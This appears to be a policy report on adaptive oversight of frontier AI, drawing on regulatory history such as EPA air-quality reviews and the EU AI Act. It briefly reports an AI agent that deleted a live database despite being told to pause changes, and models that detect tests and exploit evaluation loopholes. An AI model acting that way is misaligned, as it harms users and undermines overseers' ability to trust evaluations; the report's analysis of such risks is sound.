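# Adaptive institutions for monitoring AI risk

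## Why AI risk has to be watched over time

Monitoring AI risk means tracking the harm AI systems could do, the harm they already do, and whether safeguards work. Governments made this a shared task in November 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. Much of the effort since then has gone into frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program, analyse images and operate other software, whereas most earlier AI systems did one job. This report uses "developers" for the companies that train frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and "overseer" for any outside body, public or private, that monitors a developer's models or conduct.

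*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines frontier AI by what models can do rather than by a threshold of size or computing power, because the boundary shifts with the technology and with the tools and permissions that people give to models. A numerical threshold is easier to enforce, but legislators who choose one will have to keep revising it.

### The stages of a model's life

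A frontier model changes throughout its life, and so does its risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped prepare, describes a development process that starts with collecting data and continues well past release.

In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through a neural network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The training procedure adjusts the strengths of the network's connections, called weights, until performance improves. The model's abilities emerge from this process rather than being written by hand, so the developer finds out afterwards what they are. It does this through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding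 good answers. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Dangerous abilities can therefore grow after pre-training, and an overseer who looked only at the size of the pre-training run would miss them.

Developers often use a new model inside the company before releasing it to the public, a practice known as internal deployment. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, observe that developers increasingly use highly capable models to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. After a public release, users and journalists find faults, and companies often respond. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use escapes this check, yet affects what the public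 gets later and how soon, because the internal model helps to build its successors. Current laws also distinguish exempt research from regulated deployment so vaguely that they may not cover a system in daily use inside a company.

Developers turn a model into a product by connecting it to other software, such as a chat window, filters, web access and tools. This can introduce risk even if the model itself stays the same. Qiao and colleagues recount a case from July 2025 in which an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools) deleted a company's live database on an online coding platform, although the user had asked it to pause changes. A model that could only produce text could not have deleted the database. The platform responded by changing the surrounding software, separating the databases that programmers experiment on from the ones that customers depend on.

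Many more people can discover what a model does once it is released. By February 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, far more use than any testing team could simulate. Bengio and colleagues report that tests before release have become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a developer publishes a model's weights for download, it cannot recall the copies when someone finds a problem.

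Developers keep training their models after release and connect them to new data and tools, so an evaluation done in the spring may no longer describe the system in use by the autumn. Banifatemi and Amezaga argue in *Agile AI governance* that the most serious operational risks emerge only after deployment. They offer no incident figures for this, and Banifatemi's employer, Cognizant, sells monitoring software. The deleted database is enough to establish the weaker claim that some serious risks appear only in use.

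### What the developer knows and the overseer does not

At each stage the developer has information that the overseer lacks. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) identifies seven sources of the gap between AI companies and outsiders who seek evidence from them. They include the model, the training data, documents that record design decisions, logs of how the system behaves in use, computing power, and the in-house tools that make analysis practical. Access to the model alone does not close the gap, because an overseer also needs enough chips to run the larger tests and logs to learn how people use the system.

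Outsiders therefore depend on what developers choose to test and disclose. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overstates this dependence when it describes safety claims about AI as resting entirely on evaluations by companies or by vendors they select. The UK's public testing body has drawn on evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems for a single report. But such a body also needs the developer's cooperation to see a model before release or one that never leaves the company.

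Some of the gap between developers and regulators would remain even with full disclosure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) distinguishes secrecy, which disclosure can remove, from an overseer's limited ability to judge what it receives. Regulators can learn enough to talk credibly with developers without being able to build a system themselves, but the paper argues that this kind of expertise becomes inadequate as models grow more capable, especially once a model can game its evaluations. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotope ratios, and the paper claims that no redesign of institutions will provide an equivalent for AI. That forecast is stronger than the evidence supports, because test methods can improve and governments can hire people who have trained models. The distinction is still useful in practice, because a law that compels disclosure will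 do little for an agency that has nobody able to interpret the results.

There is also much that developers do not know. In 2025, several released models with additional safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Sharing more information with governments would not have settled the question, because neither the companies nor the governments knew the answer.

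### The Collingridge dilemma

Even an overseer who knew everything the developer knows would face a problem of timing. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, reconstructs the argument this way. To avoid a technology's harms, somebody must know that they exist or are coming, and somebody must be able to change the technology. Early in its life, people can change it but do not know what to change. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

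Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were still easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen its effects on city air or social life. Decades later everyone could see those effects, but by then whole economies had been built around the car. Technologies become hard to change partly because they come to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many. The other reason is political. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, a mature technology has constituencies with an interest in keeping it, and they obstruct efforts to control it. AI has begun to acquire both these dependencies and these constituencies. In a 2026 McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, cited by Qiao and colleagues, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function.

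Collingridge saw no hope of escaping the dilemma through better prediction. He advised decision-makers to prefer choices whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of his work, which includes advice to keep several technical options open, favour systems that tolerate error, and make experts less dogmatic.

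Croy raises the serious objection that correctability costs money, and nobody can tell how much to spend on it if prediction is as hopeless as Collingridge supposed. The mistakes it guards against might turn out to be trivial. When a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, a faster and less flexible course may be more reasonable. Croy answers that foresight is a matter of degree, since the consequences of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908. Frontier models are like the electric car in that each has predecessors whose failures are partly on record. The case for continuous monitoring rests on this partial predictability. Observing today's models improves the forecast for the next ones while there is still time to change them, and gives an overseer some basis for deciding how much caution is justified.

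AI also poses what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed, while acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. Firms build compliance departments around rules and officials build careers on them, so a bad early rule can become as hard to remove as a bad early technology.

How long the early period lasts depends on the pace of development, which is fast. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By the autumn, progress had also become harder to measure. METR, a research organisation, tracks the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, a lower bar than reliable completion. Qiao and colleagues reproduce METR's caution that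 estimates beyond 16 hours are highly uncertain.

### The overseers of 2026

Three public bodies recur in any account of frontier AI oversight.

- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a division of the Commerce Department, assesses new models under a voluntary testing framework.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, evaluates frontier models under agreements with developers and publishes findings.
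- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, which since August 2026 has let the Commission inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

The American body is changing. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with a presidential campaign to rename AI that Hendrix (2026) describes in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press story in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The same story in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.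 In August the White House finalised the framework the centre works under, but it had not released the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Qiao and colleagues give the broadest view of how prepared governments are. Their study, which the Beijing-based World Internet Conference published in November 2026, covers 24 countries, of which 13 are high-income, eight are upper-middle-income and three are poorer. The researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country from public documents, mainly primary sources such as laws and official notices, with a cut-off of 31 August 2026. They grouped the questions into 22 indicators under six headings and gave each country a tier from S (the highest) to D on every indicator. Tiers S and A count as "relatively stable arrangements". The study gives no overall scores or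 ranking.

| Capacity | Share of the 24 countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | about two-thirds |
| Identifying and monitoring risk signals | about two-thirds |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | more than half |
| Coordination between agencies, dedicated regulators | more than half |
| Independent verification and compliance review | more than 40% |
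| Emergency response and review after incidents | around 40% |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | fewer than 40% |
| Sharing risk information and exercises across borders | fewer than 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | around a quarter |
| Risk mitigation and control over deployment | around a fifth |

The countries have made more progress in setting up institutions than in the practical work of checking and reporting. Three-quarters of them lack a settled way to collect reports of incidents, which are events in which an AI system caused serious harm or came close to it. This is the most damaging gap in the table for an institution that is supposed to learn.

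The figures warrant some caution. A country can earn an A for its laws with one AI-specific rule at state level and one regulatory meeting about a particular product, so a high tier does not prove quality. France, Germany and Italy all receive credit for the same EU regulations. Qiao and colleagues also recorded a "no" wherever they found no public evidence, which may understate work that governments do in confidence, including testing and incident response. Some of the gap between institutions and practice could arise because laws are always published. That probably does not explain the whole gap, because a reporting channel will receive few reports if people cannot find it.

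### Early warning and room to innovate

Oversight of frontier AI aims both to warn the public of serious harm early enough to prevent it and to leave developers room to try things whose results nobody can know beforehand. These aims conflict because earlier warning generally means more testing, more disclosure and sometimes delay, all of which slow developers down.

Those who prioritize warning fear that a model will give many people the means to mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons before anyone outside the company has examined it. The heads of the leading developers have expressed the same worry in print. In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published a proposal for outside scrutiny of frontier models before release, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column reported in July.

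People who prioritize innovation fear that an approval process would slow American companies while Chinese ones carry on. The Trump administration has publicly resisted anything like a drug regulator for AI on these grounds, though according to Axios its officials concede in private that a completely hands-off approach cannot last, and fears about cyberattacks led them to intervene twice that summer over new models. Small companies and open-source developers worry that a complicated certification process would require lawyers, security teams and technical staff, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have and start-ups lack. Some critics therefore suspect that safety rules will protect the largest developers from competition. This would be a form of capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees.

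## What makes an institution adaptive

An overseer that keeps learning about models needs a way to update its rules with what it learns. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for American regulators that had managed this and called the practice planned adaptation. They use the term only for programmes in which someone has committed in advance to re-evaluate an existing policy from scratch, and someone makes a systematic effort to gather new facts for that re-evaluation.

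Most rules change eventually, often because a disaster exposes their flaws or opponents destroy their legitimacy. McCray and colleagues wanted to know whether governments could adjust policy without waiting for either. Their two conditions, planned review and continued research, support each other. People have little reason to fund research on a decision they regard as permanent, but if a review is scheduled, researchers and their funders know when new results will be useful.

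### Five programmes out of 32

American governments have long favoured reviews of existing rules in principle. A 1946 law lets affected groups petition an agency to amend a rule, and Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton each ordered agencies to re-examine their rules. Only Bush's 1992 initiative, which gave agencies 90 days, left a public record of what they did, and a senior Republican adviser on regulatory reform later wrote that it was hard to pinpoint specific changes. In *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, Bennear and Wiener (2021) attribute part of the slow progress to a mismatch between the goals of reviews and the institutions that carry them out. A government may want to know whether a rule is still relevant, how to improve it, or what can be learned from it about regulation generally, and the same office may not be suited to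 all three goals.

McCray and colleagues began with two government lawyers' summary of the 1992 reports. The summary covered nearly 40 agencies but yielded only 11 candidates. Administrative lawyers, officials and others suggested 12 more, and nine government-wide initiatives brought the total to 32. Most of the 32 were in environmental, health and safety regulation.

The researchers then checked whether each initiative had happened and whether it had changed the substance of a rule rather than its paperwork. More than half failed this check. Six were announcements of review cycles of two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had carried them out. Nor could they confirm that the Federal Aviation Administration had followed through on its plan to ask the public to nominate its three worst rules. The White House budget office did collect public nominations,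 which named 71 rules. Agencies were supposed to defend 23 of them in writing, but by 2004 the office had evidently abandoned the effort.

In a few of the remaining initiatives, agencies amended or repealed rules without a concerted effort to find out what the rules had done. In several more, agencies studied the effects of their rules but did not adjust the rules in response. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, produced a series of reports on past road-safety rules, but its staff told the researchers that they knew of no case in which anyone had used the studies to adjust a rule. The UK AI Security Institute could fail in the same way, since it tests models but makes no rules.

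The five programmes that survived deal with air quality, aviation safety, the safety of drugs already on the market, human nutrition and animal nutrition. The count is rough because the search was informal and programmes that researchers could not confirm may still have existed. McCray and colleagues also did not measure whether the five produced better rules than ordinary regulation would have. The survey is better evidence that an order to review old rules, even from a president, often has no results that researchers can find.

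### Separate roles and outside pressure

In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide whether to change the rule. Accident investigators, for instance, work outside the agency that certifies aircraft. In four of the five, the assessment involves the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that guards its independence from the government departments that pay for its studies. This separation is meant to keep political pressure on the decision from influencing the assessment.

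This pattern is suggestive, but McCray and colleagues do not report how the 27 rejected initiatives divided the same roles. If many of them also kept assessors separate from decision-makers, separation cannot explain why the five succeeded. Separation may even encourage learning without changing if the assessors are so remote that nobody has to answer them. An overseer that separates the roles therefore also needs to require the decision-maker to respond to the assessment.

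McCray and colleagues also conclude that adaptation came from outside the agencies. Congress, rather than the Environmental Protection Agency, wrote regular reviews into the air-quality law, adding them as a detail late in the process of reconciling two versions of the bill. Congress also made the accident investigators independent, and the push for stronger drug surveillance started outside the drug regulator. The paper gives no comparable history for the two nutrition programmes, so this finding rests on three cases.

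The nutrition programmes are more useful as a warning about funding. Panels of scientists used to revise the recommended human intakes about every five years, with core funding from the National Institutes of Health until 1995. Since then, according to the survey, each review has had to wait for a group of sponsors, and the 2008 review of vitamin D and calcium needed nine government agencies to sponsor it.

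### Neighbouring ideas

Several other ways of keeping rules flexible resemble planned adaptation but lack at least one of its conditions. Legislators often write a broad standard, such as a duty to take due care, and leave officials and courts to apply it to new situations. This can work for a long time. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), a conference report from the International Risk Governance Center in Lausanne, describes how Britain allowed trials of driverless cars by reinterpreting existing rules, some of them over 150 years old.

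Reinterpretation fails when the law's basic categories stop fitting the technology. *Adaptive Regulation* (Schrepel, 2026) uses the EU's AI Act as an example. The draft of April 2021 classified AI systems by their purpose, such as healthcare or education, and attached duties to each level of risk. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a single model could help with a diagnosis, write a poem and produce software, so it didn't fit a single risk level. Legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models, which was fairly easy because the Act had not yet passed. This is stronger evidence against sorting AI by purpose than against broad language. A general duty to prevent foreseeable serious harm might still have worked after ChatGPT appeared, though it would have given developers little guidance.

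Enforcement discretion lets officials enforce a rule leniently for a firm or a practice without changing the rule. Officials haven't committed to examining the evidence, and outsiders may not notice the change. An agency can still learn from exemptions if it studies them. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error* (2019) suggests comparing firms that received a waiver with firms that did not. Where a rule exempts companies with revenues below $100 million, an agency can compare those at $99 million with those at $101 million.

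A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. The deadline forces a decision but provides no evidence to inform it, and if the legislature is deadlocked on that date, the rule lapses even if it is still needed. Under responsive regulation, an agency starts with persuasion and escalates to penalties, so it adapts to each firm's conduct rather than to new knowledge about the rule.

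Regulatory sandboxes let firms try new products at limited scale, under supervision and with some rules relaxed. They can produce good evidence, and the AI Act requires national authorities to report on theirs every year. However, unless someone is required to use the results to reconsider the general rule, regulators learn from the sandbox without changing the rule.

### Discretionary and automatic adjustment

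The programmes in the McCray survey all depend on somebody deciding to change a rule or a standard. In *Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies*, Bennear and Wiener point out that a rule can also adjust without a new decision. They define adaptive regulation as a process that allows people to learn and modify policy over time, using data they collect and analyse. Adjustment is discretionary if the regulator has to act after the original rule is in force, and automatic if not. Bennear and Wiener call these "planned" and "intrinsic", so their "planned" covers only discretionary adjustment. Their example of discretionary adjustment is air-quality standards. Their automatic example is the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market among north-eastern US states whose permit reserve releases extra permits once the price reaches a set level.

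Bennear and Wiener compare automatic and discretionary adjustment by speed and breadth. An automatic rule can change at once, without a committee or a lawsuit, but only in the direction its designers provided for. A discretionary review takes longer but can replace the rule's basic concepts. In their decision tree, a regulator first asks whether the rule's net benefits are likely to change considerably. If not, a fixed rule will do. If so, the regulator asks whether there is already enough data to set the thresholds for automatic adjustment, and considers the politics of changing the rule later.

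Data on frontier AI are mostly too sparse for automatic adjustment to work alone. A legislature could require outside review of any model that scores above a set threshold on a test of hacking ability. But developers improve their models until the test no longer distinguishes between them, so someone would have to keep replacing both the threshold and the test.

A hybrid of predefined triggers and periodic review is more realistic. IRGC describes how the Dutch flood-protection programme uses both. Preparations for a larger measure, such as work on a levee, begin as soon as monitoring shows a predefined signal value. Officials also review the programme every 12 years and may revise the standards.

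### Proposals for generative AI

*Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) applies this thinking to AI systems that produce text, images and other content. It takes the term adaptive governance from environmental policy. Craig and Ruhl (2014) treat a 1978 volume edited by the ecologist C. S. Holling as the founding description of adaptive management, a related idea in that field.

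Reuel and Undheim want committees inside government, with permanent officials and invited outside experts, to review technical progress regularly. A law could allow a shorter procedure for new requirements the committees recommend, and could fix the dates of revisions in advance. Organisations would have to register AI incidents and development work in central databases. Governments would also direct a share of AI investment, perhaps 3%, to governance and safety. The paper cites a forecast of nearly $200 billion in worldwide AI investment by 2025, 3% of which is about $6 billion a year. The 3% is taken from the share of US national income that goes to research and development, not from an estimate of what good oversight costs.

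These proposals include both a commitment to revise and a supply of evidence. They separate roles less well, because the same committees would follow the technology and lead the revisions. Reuel and Undheim also treat government, industry, academia, civil society and citizens as equally important, with government as a facilitator and "not as the ultimate judge". But someone has to decide the outcome of a re-evaluation. If the rules don't specify who, whoever can send the most staff to the meetings has the advantage, and that is usually industry.

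Reuel and Undheim distinguish adaptive governance from traditional governance partly by its speed. Amending rules quickly without new evidence would be changing without learning, and they accept that haste could leave too little time for analysis. They propose scheduling periods of deeper study and public consultation within the faster cycle.

### The argument for adaptive AI oversight

The case for overseeing AI in this way needs four premises, and if any of them is false a fixed rule may do better:

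1. The facts on which a rule depends will change.
2. An overseer can detect the change.
3. Somebody can alter the rule in time.
4. The gain from altering it exceeds the cost of instability.

Critics of new AI rules say that AI mostly gives people new ways to commit old wrongs. The International Center for Law & Economics, a US research centre, argues that technology-neutral statutes already address most AI-related harms, because agencies enforce the laws on deception, discrimination and unsafe products whether or not an algorithm was involved. This is a good reason not to write an AI version of every existing law, but it is a weaker argument against rules that depend on what models can do, which keeps changing. Legislators need some idea of models' abilities to decide which ones need outside testing, whereas a court can apply the law of fraud without knowing how capable next year's models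 will be.

Facts also change because firms respond to rules, as Paz (2025) emphasises in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*. Reuel and Undheim expect developers to respond to a threshold based on the computing power used in training by splitting a model into several products that each stay just below it. Such a rule could go out of date even if the technology did not change.

**Detection.** Gathering evidence costs money. Some officials told McCray and colleagues that writing new rules already stretched their budgets and that they could not afford to re-examine old ones. Even the Dutch flood planners find it hard to tell a real signal from noise, and in AI, expert knowledge can be out of date within months. But when legislators pass a rule, they can list the few assumptions it rests on, so that the overseer can concentrate on those instead of tracking everything. Some evidence is also cheap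 to gather, such as comparisons between firms on either side of an exemption.

**Time to act.** The AI Act took about three years from proposal to approval, and a review every four or five years would span several generations of frontier models. This makes timing the hardest premise to satisfy. One solution is to let an agency amend technical details quickly while the legislature keeps control of the basic concepts. Under EU law, the European Commission can already update many annexes without full legislation, but it must go back to the legislature to change the definition of an AI system.

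Each time a rule is reopened, lobbyists also get another chance to influence it. McCray and colleagues speculate that public-interest groups have not campaigned for reviews because they expect companies to have the advantage in repeated contests. A fixed rule protects these groups only partially, since companies can ask for changes whenever a friendly government takes office. A scheduled review makes it harder for lobbyists to win by misstating the facts if the evidence is published and prepared by people who do not answer to the decision-maker. The decision-maker can still give in to lobbyists for other reasons, so independent assessment reduces capture but does not prevent it.

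Companies invest more readily when they expect rules to last, and according to IRGC's conference report, they fear that revisions will only make rules stricter. Regulators worry about their credibility, because companies may see little point in complying with a rule that might soon be relaxed, and an agency that changes its mind can look weak or open to pressure. IRGC's *A short introduction to 'Planned Adaptive Regulation'* (2015) argues that some instability is unavoidable when the technology is changing. A supposedly final rule becomes increasingly outdated until high costs or a crisis force an abrupt overhaul, which is harder to plan for than a scheduled review. This argument is stronger where conditions change fast than where a mediocre rule could have stood for decades without much harm.

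Regulators can lower the cost to firms by publishing timetables, phasing in new requirements and accepting compliance with either the old or the new rule during a transition, as Reuel and Undheim suggest. They can also make clear that a review may loosen a rule. IRGC's conference report gives an example of what industry loses when an outdated rule isn't loosened. Regulators once required extra metal in cast parts to allow for uncertainty about the casting process. Engineers now understand the process well, but the requirement remains.

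The worry about credibility also has a theoretical answer. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models regulation when private learning about a technology happens both as the technology grows and as time passes. It proves that an adaptive cap on the technology's growth rate gives the best worst-case guarantee, and that no other time-consistent mechanism does. A mechanism is time-consistent if the regulator will still want to follow it when the time comes. At least in this model, a policy can respond to evidence without tempting the regulator to abandon it.

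More flexibility is not always better. The Regulatory Review recommends that reviewers count the costs of changing a rule as well as the benefits. In *Legal Adaptive Capacity and How Agencies Respond to Change*, Glicksman and Camacho favour more flexibility for US public-land agencies but accept that it is not desirable everywhere. McCray and colleagues suggest reserving planned adaptation for areas with major factual uncertainty or very large stakes, and frontier AI has both.

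### Three cases

Suppose a developer publishes a safety policy for its own models, promises to revisit it every year, and runs evaluations to inform each revision. This arrangement formally meets both conditions, since the definition does not require a public body. But the company gathers the evidence, makes the decision and bears the cost of a stricter policy, and it can cancel the review. The nearest parallel in the McCray survey is the six review cycles that agencies announced for their own rules and that nobody could later confirm. A legal duty to hold the review and publish the reasons for each revision would make the promise harder to drop.

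A one-off voluntary pledge by several developers to test their models before release meets neither condition. It doesn't require anyone to check a year later whether the tests were the right ones. Reuel and Undheim still see value in such non-binding measures, because governments can use them to try out requirements before making them law. For that to work, somebody has to record what the signatories did and what resulted.

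The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 comes much closer. Schrepel compared it with seven other EU digital laws from 2022 to 2024 on 14 criteria. Nearly all eight laws schedule reviews, typically every three to five years, but only the AI Act and the Chips Act, which supports semiconductor production, define indicators to guide changes. Under the AI Act, the Commission must reassess the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses every year, and matters such as governance and enforcement every four years. The Act also establishes a board that can recommend amendments based on experience.

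The Act's provisions for evidence are less developed than its timetable. Several of the specific indicators that Schrepel lists concern how the law is working, such as the resources of national authorities, the penalties they impose and the number of small firms entering the market. The Act does require the Commission to consider technological developments and new risks, and the EU AI Office must develop a method for assessing risk. But the AI Office is part of the Commission, which alone can formally propose amendments, so the roles are less separate than in the five American programmes. Schrepel also compares what the laws require rather than what officials have done, and most of the promised reviews in the American survey failed in implementation.

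## Scientific review on a fixed schedule

Since 1977, American law has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its air-quality standards every five years. McCray and colleagues considered this the most fully developed of their five examples of planned adaptation. The EPA has usually missed the deadline, and since 2025 its leaders have tried to undo the latest revision, so the programme also shows how well a legal timetable holds up under pressure.

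Agencies have little reason to schedule reviews on their own. Wiener and Ribeiro observe in *Environmental Regulation Going Retro* that officials may hesitate to cast doubt on their own past analyses. President Obama's orders led to several hundred reviews, but very few of his administration's new rules included a plan for later review. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, called the five-year duty an "action-forcing device" in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), its ruling on the particle standard.

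### How an air-quality review works

EPA sets national limits for six common pollutants, including ozone, lead and particulate matter (tiny solid particles and droplets). To start a review, EPA's research staff write a long document, now called an Integrated Science Assessment, on what scientists know about a pollutant's effects. A committee of seven outsiders, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, then checks it and recommends any changes to the standard. The law sets the committee's deadline about a year before EPA's so that EPA can use its advice.

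The head of EPA, the Administrator, sets the limit and must choose a level that protects public health with "an adequate margin of safety". The Administrator may reject the committee's advice but must publish the reasons for any important departure from it. Opponents can then challenge the decision in court. Judges defer heavily to EPA on scientific questions, but they check that it considered the relevant evidence and explained its choice.

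The Supreme Court confirmed in 2001 that EPA may not consider cost when setting these limits. Cost is considered later, because a new standard does not by itself restrict any factory's emissions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality* (2023), EPA normally has two years to designate the areas that fail a new particle standard. States then have 18 months to submit clean-up plans, and areas with a moderate problem have until the end of the sixth calendar year after designation to comply. Even if everyone meets these deadlines, cleaner air can arrive eight years after the Administrator signs the rule.

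### Smaller particles and late reviews

The first particle standards, issued in 1971, covered particles up to about 45 micrometres across, because policymakers worried about visible black smoke. Studies later associated illness most strongly with smaller particles. In 1987 EPA changed the standards to cover particles of 10 micrometres or less, and in 1997 it added limits for fine particles of 2.5 micrometres or less. It lowered the annual limit for fine particles from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to 12 in 2012, and to 9 in 2024.

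The reviews changed both what EPA measured and how much of it EPA allowed. A rule that automatically tightened the smoke limit every year would have kept targeting the wrong particles. EPA also had better evidence because Congress gave it more money for particle research than the agency had requested. The National Academies guided a ten-year research programme towards the questions the next reviews would have to settle. McCray and colleagues wonder whether EPA would have switched to fine particles as readily without scheduled reviews, though nobody can know. They cite very uncertain estimates that controlling particles accounts for roughly two-thirds of the benefits of all US regulation.

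EPA has met the five-year deadline only twice, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its decisions on particle pollution in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020 came six to ten years apart. Some reviews began only after somebody sued. In 2005, after an environmental group sued, a federal court in Missouri gave EPA until September 2008 to finish reviewing its lead standard. The Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality* (2015) records that the 2012 particle rule was also partly a response to a court order.

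Outsiders could sue to enforce EPA's five-year deadline, even though the agency almost always misses it. They probably had no grounds to sue over review cycles that other agencies merely announced. The delays may mean that five years was too short. McCray and colleagues suggest that a longer interval might suit the pace of the science and the care that the policy decision needs.

### The fight over the committee

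Each new administration now tries to control the committee's membership. In 2018 EPA disbanded a panel of particle specialists that had supported the review. This was part of a drive to speed up reviews, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards* (2020). The remaining committee split over whether the limit of 12 was low enough, and in 2020 the Administrator kept it. President Biden's EPA dismissed the members, a step that The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees* calls unusual, and then appointed seven people, two of whom had served on the old committee.

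The new committee unanimously found the limit of 12 too high. Most members favoured 8 to 10, a minority favoured 10 to 11, and the Administrator chose 9. Some of the change came from newer studies, which EPA had assessed in a 2022 supplement. But the membership had changed too, and the effects of the two cannot be separated from the vote alone. The two returning members joined the unanimous finding, which is a small sign that the evidence mattered.

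In 2025 the second Trump administration dismissed the committee again, within days of taking office, according to E&E News' *Zeldin rebuilds Science Advisory Board*. The seats stayed empty until March 2026. EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members* (2026) lists the new members as two consultants, two state environmental officials, an eye doctor, and employees of a steelmaker and a maker of carbon black. EPA says they will give rigorous, independent advice and that the states, which have to carry out the standards, deserve a stronger voice. Critics object to the absence of academic researchers, who usually fill most of the seats, as *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* (Reilly and Guillén, 2026) reports. The eye doctor holds the seat that the law reserves for a physician, which for 50 years had gone to lung specialists, cardiologists and others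 who had studied air pollution, as Joselow (2026) reported in the *New York Times*.

Some of the dismissed advisers have set up a rival committee with support from two non-profit groups, according to E&E News' *Dismissed EPA science advisers reconvene under nonprofits*. It can publish the same kind of advice, but the Administrator has no duty to answer it. Former members have also pressed EPA to bring back specialist panels for each pollutant. They argue, in comments summarised in the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN, UCS, and former chartered CASAC Members' Comments* (2026), that seven people need such panels to cover the science in enough depth.

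The committee attracts this attention because its advice carries legal weight. A lawyer's commentary, Mondaq's *EPA Again Reconstitutes the SAB and CASAC*, argues that courts rely on the committee so heavily that a rule that follows its advice is almost certain to survive. A government that wants a different rule therefore has much to gain from choosing different advisers. Any AI panel with similar influence would face the same problem. EPA's new members all serve the same two-year term, from 2026 to 2028. Staggering the terms and limiting dismissal by law to cases of misconduct would make it harder to replace everyone at once.

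### The particle standard in court

Changing the committee did not remove the 2024 limit. To repeal it in the ordinary way, EPA would have had to propose a new rule, take public comments and defend its reasons. Instead, in November 2025, it asked the appeals court to strike the limit down. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, describes this as part of a wider pattern of the administration asking courts to remove rules it no longer wants to defend.

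EPA and the industry groups argued that the 2024 revision was unlawful because EPA made it between scheduled reviews without first repeating its full review of the science. In June 2026 the D.C. Circuit unanimously disagreed. The law requires a "thorough review" every five years but lets the Administrator revise a standard earlier, and the judges held that an early revision can focus on the most relevant new studies. Requiring a full review each time would stop EPA from responding promptly when the science changes. The Administrator must still give sound reasons and complete the full review on schedule.

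This ruling makes it easier to loosen a standard as well as to tighten one. A lawyer at the law firm Bracewell (2026) pointed out that the current EPA, which wants to reconsider the limit, now knows it can do so without a thorough review.

Businesses have a reasonable complaint about early revisions. The 2024 limit came little more than three years after EPA decided to keep the old one, which is a short time for a company planning a factory, and EPA could not take the cost into account. In August 2026 business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule* (2026) argues that EPA bypassed the process that Congress required and that the limit is holding back investment in critical infrastructure. Local governments also bear costs. Maricopa County in Arizona told EPA that it had spent tens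 of thousands of dollars in staff time on one demonstration that wildfire smoke, rather than weak local controls, had caused a bad reading. These are good arguments for longer transition periods and simpler paperwork, but weaker ones for making EPA wait, since the delay would harm the people breathing the air.

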